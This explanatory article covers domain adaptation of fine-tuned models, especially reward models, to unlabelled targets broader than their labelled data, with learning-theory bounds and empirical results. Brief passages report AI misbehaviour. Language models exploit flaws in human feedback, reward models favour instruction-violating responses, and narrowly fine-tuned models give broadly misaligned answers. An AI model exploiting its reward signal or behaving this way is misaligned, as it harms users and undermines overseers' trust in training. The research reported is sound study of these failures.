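# Adapting fine-tuned models to unlabelled data broader than their labelled training data

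## What is the problem, and how does a broader target differ from an ordinary shift?

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model on labelled examples together with unlabelled examples of the inputs on which it will have to work. A label is the right answer for an input, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. Labelling takes money or expert time, while raw inputs are often almost free, so this mix of data is common throughout applied machine learning. Most tests of UDA use inputs that merely differ from the labelled ones, such as tissue slides from a different group of hospitals. The problem is harder when the unlabelled inputs include everything the labelled data covers and much more.

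### A reward model as the running example

Developers build most modern models in two stages. In pre-training, they train a large neural network on a huge body of data that needs no human labels. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text. In fine-tuning, they train the same network further on a much smaller labelled set so that it does a particular job.

A reward model is a typical product of fine-tuning. Its labels are human preferences. A rater reads a prompt x and two responses, and marks the better one, y⁺, against the other, y⁻. From many such comparisons the network learns a function r(x, y) that gives any response a single score. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains why developers usually start from a large language model here: the scoring needs an understanding of language that such a model already has. The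 usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises that chance to about 88%. Fine-tuning adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices the raters made. Developers then train a language model to write responses that score well, so mistakes in the reward model pass into the language model's behaviour.

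Suppose the raters compared only short, simple answers, such as the capital of a country, a two-sentence summary or a polite reply to a complaint. The developer then uses the reward model on every kind of request that users send, which includes short questions but also contracts, long computer programs, proofs and medical histories. The developer has many of these requests and responses, but no preferences for them. UDA is an attempt to use this unlabelled data to improve the reward model.

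### Source, target and support

A distribution describes which inputs can occur and how often each one does. The labelled examples come from the source distribution, S, and the model must work on the target distribution, T. In the running example, an input is a prompt with a pair of responses. S contains short, simple pairs, while T contains pairs for everything users ask for.

Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, write the aim of UDA as finding the model f with the lowest target error:

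L_T(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with x drawn from T and y from the true labelling rule p*(y | x).

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L_T is the share of target inputs that the model gets wrong. The developer can measure the error on S but can't compute L_T from the available data, because the target inputs have no labels y. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) asks when, and by what algorithm, a small source error guarantees a small target error. This guarantee cannot always hold, because the two distributions may be too far apart.

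Researchers sort the differences between S and T by what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. For example, a given pair of draft contracts appears far more often in the user logs than in the labelled set, but the better draft is the same in both. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) gives the example of a source with 50% dogs and 50% cats and a target with 25% dogs and 75% cats. In the strict version of label shift, the dogs in the target look like the dogs in the source. Preference pairs show little label shift of this kind, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary.

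The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Much of the older theory assumes that the support of the source covers that of the target, so that every target input could have turned up among the labelled examples, if only rarely. Reweighting then offers a remedy: count a labelled example more heavily when its kind is commoner in the target. The 2019 paper on relaxed alignment points out that real problems violate this assumption. A broad target violates it by definition, and no weight, however large, brings a long program into a labelled set that has none. (With text the word "support" needs some loosening, since almost any string has some tiny chance of appearing. What counts in practice is whether the labelled set contains anything that resembles the input.)

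### The broad target as a mixture

Let s be the covered share, the fraction of the target that resembles the labelled source, and let N be the distribution of all the rest. The target is then a mixture:

T = s·S + (1 − s)·N.

To draw an input from T, draw from S with probability s and from N otherwise. Because error is an average over inputs, it splits in the same proportions. Writing ε for the error rate on each distribution,

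ε_T = s·ε_S + (1 − s)·ε_N.

Say that short, simple answers make up a tenth of what users ask for, that the reward model picks the wrong response in 2% of those comparisons, and that it picks wrongly in 30% of the others. Then ε_T = 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 0.2% + 27% = 27.2%. A test set held back from the labelled data shows 2%, and goes on showing 2% whatever s may be:

| Covered share s | Error on a source test set | Error on the target |
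|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 16.0% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 27.2% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 29.7% |

With s = 0.1, a perfect score on the source would lower target error only to 27.0%, whereas cutting the error on N from 30% to 20% would lower it to 18.2%. So nearly all of the possible gain is on N, where there are no labels. Source error alone also can't show how large the target error is. If ε_N could be anything from 0 to 100%, a source error of 2% is compatible with a target error anywhere from 0.2% to 90.2%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption that links N to S. Fine-tuning can also leave a model less reliable on N than a method that uses the same labels but changes the model less.

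The figures of 2% and 30% are invented for the arithmetic, but real reward models also show gaps that a source test misses. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic Helpful, a public set of human preferences, and tested it on that set and on HelpSteer3. Preferred answers average 56 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. The model chose the preferred answer in 72.6% of held-out Anthropic Helpful pairs and 67.8% of HelpSteer3 pairs, a drop of about five points. The same network scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 after training on that set's own labels, so the shortfall there is more than eleven points, even though Anthropic Helpful has over six times as many training pairs.

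This shortfall cannot all be attributed to longer answers, because it is about as large in the other direction, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets also differ in their prompts, the sources of their responses and how annotators judged them, so the covariate shift assumption may fail too. HelpSteer3 is also a different target rather than a broader one, because it does not contain the short-answer data.

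Real user traffic shows a similar pattern. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models and split them by date, type of user and place. They fine-tuned 81 language models, each on one slice, and tested each on a slice it had not seen, against an oracle fine-tuned on prompts from the same slice as the test. With GPT-4o as the judge, the mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the slices were groups of users. The loss rate measures how often the oracle's answer was better, not by how much, but the results clearly show that what a model learns from one group's requests carries over poorly to another's.

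### Different targets and broader ones

*WILDS*, a benchmark of real-world shifts, offers a convenient notation for telling the two apart. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, treat all data as coming from a set of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions, and write the training and test distributions as mixtures of them with different weights q:

P_train = Σ q_d^train · P_d and P_test = Σ q_d^test · P_d.

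In domain generalization, the training and test domains are disjoint. In subpopulation shift, every test domain already occurs in training, and only the domains' weights change. A broad target is the reverse of subpopulation shift, because every training domain occurs in the test data, which also includes domains that training lacks. If the training domains keep their relative proportions, the covered share s is the sum of their weights in the test data.

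Two tasks in Qu and Xie show how easily different cases get grouped together as UDA. In the wildlife task, the labelled photographs come from 243 cameras and the target photographs from 48 others, so the source and target share no cameras. In the astronomy task, a model must sort objects into 14 types by how their brightness varies over time. Experts have labelled only bright, nearby objects, but the target is broad in the full sense because it includes everything the telescope observed, much of it faint and distant.

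### Three situations behind the word "broader"

The mildest case is a shortage of labels, where the few available are still drawn from the whole target. Wu and Choudhury (2025) tested this in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, using ten labelled comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same data set of safety preferences, with 7,500 comparisons for testing. Here s is 1 and N is empty. Ten examples cannot show every kind of case, but no kind was excluded. The source-only baseline, the same pre-trained model fine-tuned on the labels alone, already reached 82% to 86%, depending on which ten examples it was given.

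The problem is worse when the labels come from only one region of the target, as in the running example, because more labels of the same sort still leave N without any. Wu and Choudhury also run a similar test, with human-scored short fragments of argument as the source and long student essays as the target. The source-only baseline's scores had a rank correlation of 0.508 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order, while an oracle trained on labelled essays reached 0.855. Strictly speaking, the essays are a different target rather than a broader one, since the short fragments do not appear among them as items to be scored, but the step from simple to complex is the same.

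A target may also contain new classes or new tasks. Standard UDA rules this out by assuming that the source and target have the same categories, which *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) calls a closed set. *Advances in Multimodal Adaptation and Generalization* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists open-set and universal adaptation among the variants that relax this assumption. Open-set methods allow for target classes with no labelled examples, and universal methods assume no particular relation between the source and target classes.

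A reward model's possible labels never change, because one response or the other is always better, but the criterion for choosing between them can be new. For example, raters who compared replies for politeness never had to decide whether a program runs. Their labels give no information about that part of the rule, even if covariate shift holds exactly and every pair has one fixed right answer. Early reward models were narrow in this way, built to judge summaries or the helpfulness and harmlessness of a chat assistant. Newer ones struggle with varied criteria too. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that call for diverse preferences, and the best model picked the right response 49.27% of the time. A log of user requests will usually contain uncovered inputs under both familiar and new criteria, with nothing to mark which is which.

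### Neighbouring problems

Semi-supervised learning also combines labelled and unlabelled examples, but it aims to improve performance on the distribution the labels came from. Learning from a few labels drawn from the whole target is therefore semi-supervised learning rather than UDA proper. Dong and colleagues define domain generalisation as training without any target data. Test-time adaptation takes a model already trained on source data and updates it on unlabelled target inputs as they arrive, without reusing the source data.

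### Why the uncovered part matters for AI

Labelled sets are seldom a random sample of the inputs a model will be used on, because people label what they can judge. The astronomers lack labels for faint objects because the follow-up observations cost too much, and the reward-model developer lacks preferences on long proofs because few raters can check them. In both cases, the property that keeps an input out of the labelled set also tends to make it difficult, which is a reason to expect ε_N to be well above ε_S.

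*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the same two facts. Training data determines a model's behaviour only on the narrow range of inputs it contains, and many functions agree on those inputs but differ on others. People also cannot reliably judge what an AI system does in every situation it may face. Asking raters to label the hard inputs anyway can backfire because, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) warns, language models learn to copy the mistakes in human demonstrations and to exploit flaws in human feedback.

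Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, study this experimentally with a pre-trained language model, a set of easy labelled examples and a set of hard unlabelled ones. They note that this resembles semi-supervised learning, except that the two sets differ in difficulty rather than size. They score the methods against true labels for hard test examples. They have these labels only because their tasks are stand-ins for work beyond human judgement, for which true labels would not exist.

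## Why does fine-tuning on narrow data make a model less reliable elsewhere?

Pre-training exposes a language model to contracts, programs and proofs, so even before fine-tuning, the network may contain much of the knowledge a reward model needs to judge long responses. Fine-tuning on short answers can damage this knowledge, even when nothing in the labels contradicts it. The labels may also fit several rules equally well, and the network may learn one that fails on data unlike the labelled examples.

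### How feature distortion works

To turn a pre-trained network into a classifier or a reward model, developers usually replace its last layer with a new one, called the head, whose weights start out random. The layers below the head turn each input into features, a list of numbers that describe the input. Full fine-tuning adjusts the head and the features together, while linear probing freezes the features and trains only the head. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed that full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on inputs very different from the labelled training data, and proved this for a network of two linear layers.

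That network predicts f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B computes k features and v holds the head's weights. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the right answers, the training loss is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖² and its gradient with respect to B is

∇_B = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Each row of this gradient is a linear combination of training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, so that Xu = 0, the gradient has no component along u, and Bu keeps its pre-trained value however long the model trains. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features in directions spanned by the training inputs and leaves them unchanged in orthogonal directions, but the same head has to work with both the changed and unchanged features.

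As an invented example, let x₁ be a property that varies among short answers and x₂ a property found only in long programs, so x₂ = 0 throughout the source. Pre-training has produced one feature, x₁ + x₂, and the correct score is twice that feature. Linear probing finds a head of 2, which is correct for both kinds of input. Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 raises the head and the weight on x₁ together until their product reaches 2. With very small steps, it ends with a head of about 1.25 and a weight on x₁ of about 1.60, while the weight on x₂ is still 1. The model now computes about 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on the source but gives x₂ little more than 60% of its correct weight.

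Kumar and colleagues' main theorem puts a floor under the target error at every moment of full fine-tuning:

√L_T ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖)/(1 + ‖w\*‖)² − δ ].

L_T is the mean squared error on the target, σ is the size of the target inputs in their weakest direction, and w\* is the true weights. c is the overlap between the pre-trained features and the directions missing from the source. φ is how misaligned the initial head is with the correct one, and δ is how far the pre-trained features are from ideal ones. With ideal features and a random head, the lower bound on fine-tuning's target error is above zero, whereas linear probing has no target error. Stopping early doesn't avoid this error, because the bound holds throughout training.

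The theorem requires a target that extends beyond the directions in the source, as a broad target does. It also requires good features, since the lower bound disappears when δ is large. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has the lower source error because it can correct them on the source data.

### Training the head first

Since the trouble starts with a bad head, Kumar and colleagues suggest finding a good one by linear probing and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the small example the head would start at 2, the training error would already be zero, and nothing would move. They compared the three methods on image classification, with these average accuracies:

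| Method | Source test sets | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

In one test, the labelled images were sketches and the shifted ones were photographs, paintings and clip art. Full fine-tuning got 55.5% of the shifted images right, linear probing 79.7% and the two-step method 80.7%. Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on only two of the ten shifts, and in both, the new images closely replicate the source images. Even when Kumar and colleagues used target labels to pick the best stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

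The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than for the accuracy gap. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas in the linear theory features outside the source's directions don't move at all. The two-step method moved both by 0.0011 or less.

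All ten targets differed from the source rather than containing it. A rough figure for a broad target comes from mixing the two columns of the table in proportion to the covered share s. Full fine-tuning then beats linear probing only when s is above about 0.76, and the two-step method is ahead at every s. (The columns average over different numbers of data sets, so the crossing point is only indicative.)

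Linear probing is sometimes less robust than full fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest out-of-distribution robustness (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). Weaker pre-trained features could explain this result, since Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning outperformed linear probing on shifted images when they replaced their pre-trained network with an older, worse version.

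### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Some pre-trained models can do the task before any fine-tuning. OpenAI's CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and their captions, can classify a photograph by choosing the caption that fits it best from several options, such as "a photo of a lemon". In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on five shifted versions, which include sketches and objects in odd positions, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

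Their remedy takes each weight in the network and averages its values before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁.

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, ImageNet accuracy was 86.8% and the shifted average was 76.9%, both higher than for the original or the fine-tuned model. The method needs no further training, and the final model takes no extra compute to run.

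When fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The original CLIP tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned version on ImageNet, so the model better suited to an image usually determines the averaged prediction. It is more surprising that averaging works for a whole network, since averaging two independently trained networks normally gives useless predictions. It seems to work here because fine-tuning starts from CLIP's original weights, θ₀, and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact shape of that region as an open problem.

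A reward model with a new, random head has no usable original version to average with. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) addressed the same problem in image models by averaging the linear-probing model with the model that full fine-tuning produces from it. On wildlife photographs and tissue slides, they found that training the head first and averaging weights both often failed to improve robustness when labels were few, although averaging did help when the starting model was CLIP. For language models, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports gains from averaging on mathematics problems, but mostly within the subject of the training data.

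### When the labels fit more than one rule

Even if fine-tuning keeps the pre-trained features intact, the head can learn to rely on the wrong ones. When the labelled comparisons are short and simple, the more accurate response may also be the friendlier one and the more typical piece of writing. A reward model that relies on typical writing then makes no mistakes until it is given a comparison in which the more typical response isn't the better one.

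In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how well reward models generalize across 69 pairs of source and target data. They fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-30B to choose the response that better follows an instruction. In some pairs, the source and target data differ widely in subject or difficulty, while other pairs test for a particular mistake. The benchmark's rules forbid methods that group the unlabelled target examples, so the results apply to source-only training and not to unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA).

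Transfer between distant subjects was often good. A model fine-tuned on Python problems chose correctly on 84% of US history questions. But in one kind of probing test, the models often preferred the response that disobeyed the instruction. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, even though using them would earn $100. The models also favoured accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues concluded that reward models do not learn to judge instruction-following by default.

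Average accuracy across all the shifts was 66%, where guessing gives 50%. The models chose the response with the lower perplexity more often than they chose the correct one, 70% of the time. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so picking the lower-perplexity response needs no labels and favours text that resembles the pre-training data. It is unclear why the models' choices agreed with this rule. If fine-tuning had taught them to use perplexity as a shortcut, the agreement should have been strongest where the shortcut worked best on the source data, but that correlation was weak (0.2).

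LLaMA-30B came close to 100% on most targets after fine-tuning on a few hundred of their own labels, so lack of ability explains little of the shortfall. On the 15 hardest shifts, standard fine-tuning improved on the perplexity rule by only 4% of what the model could do, out of a possible 48% or so. A method that reads the answer from a direction in the model's internal activations gained 12%, but was near or below chance on six of the 15. Clymer and colleagues chose these shifts partly because standard fine-tuning failed on them, which biases the comparison towards the alternatives. On the distant but innocent shifts, both methods gained 7%.

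LLaMA-30B is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models are, but the problem remains. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched a large pool of unlabelled, open-domain prompts for cases where reward models disagreed, used an oracle to judge which was right, and found systematic failures.

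### What newer language models do after narrow fine-tuning

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, give evidence that fine-tuned models generalise better when they have good features. They pre-trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on angles that mixed the two groups. Median accuracy was 0.89 on new questions like those in training, but accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Models whose weights changed less tended to generalise better (a correlation of −0.40). In a separate experiment, supplying the cities' true coordinates as features raised accuracy on mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90.

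Much of the work on large models compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) found that only the gains from RL carried over to unseen rules in its tests. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models both ways on identical data. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 77.6% on a test of common-sense questions before training, 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 76.1% after RL. Supervised fine-tuning had quickly added many specialised features inside the networks, while RL had largely kept the original ones.

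In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) attribute the difference to how far each method moves a model's outputs. They measure this as the average KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π on inputs x from the new task, E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)], which is zero when the two give every answer the same probability. This measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. RL stays close to the original because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. In the image experiment, they also worked out which correct labels would move the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so the choice of algorithm matters mainly because it affects which answers the model learns.

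More recent results suggest that the slogan is too simple. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on far more answers than supervised fine-tuning. In their comparison, it had eight per question instead of one. RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning matched this when it had as many answers, and did better with a suitable mixture of them. But 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so this approach still largely depends on RL.

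The length of training also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. Some skills outside mathematics were worse after one pass through the data than before, but after eight passes accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science. Training on lower-quality solutions instead lowered the programming score to 20.4%. Even the good data made the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

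Narrow training can also change behaviour that the labels don't cover. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they behaved harmfully on subjects unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026). Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, induced 24 traits one at a time and measured the effect on the others. The typical side effect on another trait was about a quarter as large as the intended change, and neither the models themselves nor Claude Opus 5.5 could predict these effects well.

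These studies mostly test models on general behaviour or on tasks other than the one they were fine-tuned on, while the reward-model developer needs the model to do the same task on different inputs. The RL comparison applies least directly to reward models, because a standard reward model outputs a score and doesn't generate answers that could be reinforced.

### Does changing fewer weights help?

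Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes only a small number of weights, which might seem to protect the rest. In the most common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes each pre-trained m × n weight matrix and trains a correction to it. The correction is the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, where r is small (*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, 2026). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

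Studies disagree on whether LoRA reduces forgetting compared with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, an older language model, lost 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, although its final average accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% against 64.5%. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports about the same amount of forgetting with both methods. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), LoRA lost more on unrelated tests than full fine-tuning did, 6.0 points against 4.7. A low-rank correction can still change a model's outputs a great deal, so training few weights does not guarantee that the model stays reliable elsewhere. GENIES used LoRA for its standard fine-tuning, and its reward models still learned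 the wrong rules.

### Choosing the source-only baseline

None of these methods uses unlabelled target data, so they are the baselines that adaptation has to beat. The choice of baseline can decide whether adaptation appears to work. On the shifted images in Kumar and colleagues' tests, a UDA method with 66% accuracy would beat full fine-tuning by almost seven points but fall nearly three points short of training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model. Connect Later, whose astronomy task appeared earlier, builds on this two-step method.

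Wortsman and colleagues found two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under distribution shift that differed by as much as eight points. A researcher who tries many settings for a new method and only one for the baseline could therefore report a gain of that size from the learning rate alone. Choosing the baseline's settings by target accuracy would unfairly favour the baseline, because a developer without target labels can't choose settings that way.

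A fair comparison therefore starts every method from the same pre-trained model, gives each the same tuning effort, and selects settings without target labels. It should include full fine-tuning, linear probing, head-first training and weight averaging, since none of them is best in every case. If the original model can do the task without fine-tuning, as CLIP can, the comparison should also include its score.

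## What can be proved about inputs that resemble no labelled example?

Learning theory offers guarantees that a reward model with few mistakes on short answers also makes few on the whole target, but each one assumes something about how the uncovered inputs relate to the labelled ones. Without such an assumption, no algorithm is guaranteed to beat a coin toss on the uncovered inputs, even with a good source-only baseline and a large log of unlabelled requests.

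### The Ben-David bound

The best-known guarantee comes from work that the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and several co-authors published between 2006 and 2010. It concerns a class H of classifiers, such as all the functions that one network can compute with different weights, and problems with two possible labels. In the form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, restates, every classifier h in the class satisfies

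ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. D is a divergence, a measure of how different the two input distributions look to classifiers in H:

D = sup |P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|, over all pairs h, h′ in H.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. It involves no labels, so unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it. (Many papers write d_HΔH for twice this quantity and halve it in the bound.) The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_S(h) + ε_T(h), that any single classifier in the class achieves on the two distributions.

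To prove the bound, let h\* be that best single classifier. If h gets a target input wrong, then either h\* also gets it wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + P_T(h ≠ h\*). By the definition of D, h and h\* disagree at most D more often on the target than on the source. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong there, so P_S(h ≠ h\*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

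For a broad target, T = s·S + (1 − s)·N, the covered part cancels, so D is 1 − s times the divergence between S and N. If H is rich enough to contain two classifiers that agree on every short answer and disagree on everything else, that divergence is 1, and with s = 0.1, D is 0.9. For a reward model with 2% source error, the bound then guarantees only that target error is at most 2% + 90% + λ, a ceiling of 92% or more. The bound adds nothing here, because splitting the error into its covered and uncovered parts already gave a ceiling of 90.2% without any theory.

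A more restricted class has a smaller D, because its classifiers can disagree less on N. But it may contain no classifier that is good on both short answers and long programs, and then λ is large. The developer can't check this, since λ depends on target labels. Even D is hard to calculate. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that known methods need exponential time even for halfspaces, which are classifiers that divide the inputs with a single flat boundary.

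However, an upper bound near 100% allows failure but does not predict it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) cites a standard test in which the source is MNIST (plain handwritten digits) and the target is MNIST-M (such digits over colour photographs). The two supports are disjoint, so a rich class of classifiers has D = 1. Yet in earlier work, models trained on MNIST alone classified more than 55% of the MNIST-M images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. UDA methods reached more than 80%, and models trained on target labels more than 95%.

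### Two labellings that fit the same data

The bound applies to a classifier trained without the unlabelled target data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can escape the bound without further assumptions, even if it uses that data.

Their main example can be illustrated with a thousand positions on a line. The source is the 500 odd positions, all labelled 0, and the target is the 500 even positions. H is the class of thresholds, each of which predicts 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree only on the stretch between them, where the numbers of odd and even positions differ by at most one, so D is only 1/500, or 0.2%. Covariate shift also holds, because each position has one fixed label.

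Consider two possible labellings of the target, g, which gives every even position the label 1, and g′, which gives every even position the label 0. Both agree with all the source labels, so an algorithm receives the same data in either case: odd positions labelled 0 and even positions with no label. Whatever classifier it returns, the prediction at each even position is wrong under exactly one of the two labellings. The classifier's errors under g and g′ therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. When the samples are random, by the theorem, the error under one of the labellings is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The argument holds for samples of any size, so more data does not help.

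Under g, λ is 100%, since a threshold that labels an even position correctly tends to mislabel its odd neighbour. Ben-David and colleagues show that a small λ alone is not enough for the guarantee. In a variation of the example, the target occupies the even positions of one short stretch, and only a small share of the source lies in that stretch. A threshold can then predict either label there while adding little source error, so λ is small under both labellings, but the algorithm still can't determine which one is true. The divergence D is large in this variation. A large network trained for a broad target is in a similar position, because it can fit almost any labelling of N without losing accuracy on S.

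The argument carries over to a broad target with a small change. Suppose g and g′ agree on S and disagree on all of N. A model may be right on the covered part under both, so its two target errors add up to at least 1 − s, and one of them is at least (1 − s)/2, which is 45% when s = 0.1. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an error below 45%. A model that is perfect on the covered tenth and labels everything else by coin toss also averages 45%. Zhao states the general version, which needs only a set of inputs with zero probability in the source and positive probability in the target.

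Two groups of raters could agree about every short answer and have opposite preferences about every long one. If only short answers are labelled, the labels and the log of user requests are the same whichever group the developer wants to please, so the data cannot determine which preferences the reward model should learn.

Simple and natural rules can also conflict in this way, though opposite preferences on every long answer may seem contrived. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. The rules "predict 1 if the second feature is positive" and "predict 1 if the first feature is negative" both make no mistakes on the source, but they give opposite answers on every target input. In a reward model, the two features could be accuracy and bluntness, if the accurate response is always the friendlier one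 among short answers and always the blunter one among contract reviews.

### Average problems instead of the worst one

These proofs assume target labels chosen to defeat the algorithm, but real labels do not arise that way. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with an average. They start with a probability distribution over problems, which represents the developer's beliefs about how the source, target and labelling rule are related. They then calculate the lowest average error any algorithm could reach.

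One of their examples has a partly covered target. The inputs are numbers, and the correct label is 1 for every number at or above a cut-off c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The target is spread evenly over the same range. If all the labelled examples lie outside this range, they give no information about c. The best guess for c is then 0, which gives an average error of 25%. If the labelled examples also cover the half of the target below −½ and above ½, the average error falls by three quarters, to about 6%. The labels then reveal the exact value of c if it lies in the covered half, and otherwise narrow it to the range from −½ to ½. They help with uncovered inputs only because the same cut-off applies to every input.

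In another example, the labelled points lie on a vertical line segment, with one label above the midpoint and the other below it. The target lies on a parallel segment to the right, at an unknown height. The developer knows that the true boundary is a straight line through the midpoints of both segments. The unlabelled target points then show where the boundary runs, the source labels show which side is which, and the error can be zero. Yet D = 1, its highest possible value. (Mixing some source inputs into the target, which would make it a broad one, would not spoil this solution, because the developer could recognise them and set them aside.)

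Dong, Liu and Mao also derive a lower bound on the error. Let U be the average uncertainty about a target label, in bits, once the algorithm has seen all the data. With two possible labels, no algorithm can have an average error below U²/4. In the example with no coverage, U is 0.72 and the lower bound is 13%, while the true minimum is 25%. Calculating U requires the probability distribution over problems, and they acknowledge that developers often can't specify one precisely. A reward-model developer would have to assign a probability to every way in which preferences about contracts might relate to preferences about short replies.

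### Why reweighting cannot reach uncovered inputs

Importance weighting, the formal version of reweighting, does have a guarantee, but it depends on coverage. If p_S(x) and p_T(x) are the probability densities of an input in the source and the target, each labelled example gets the weight

w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

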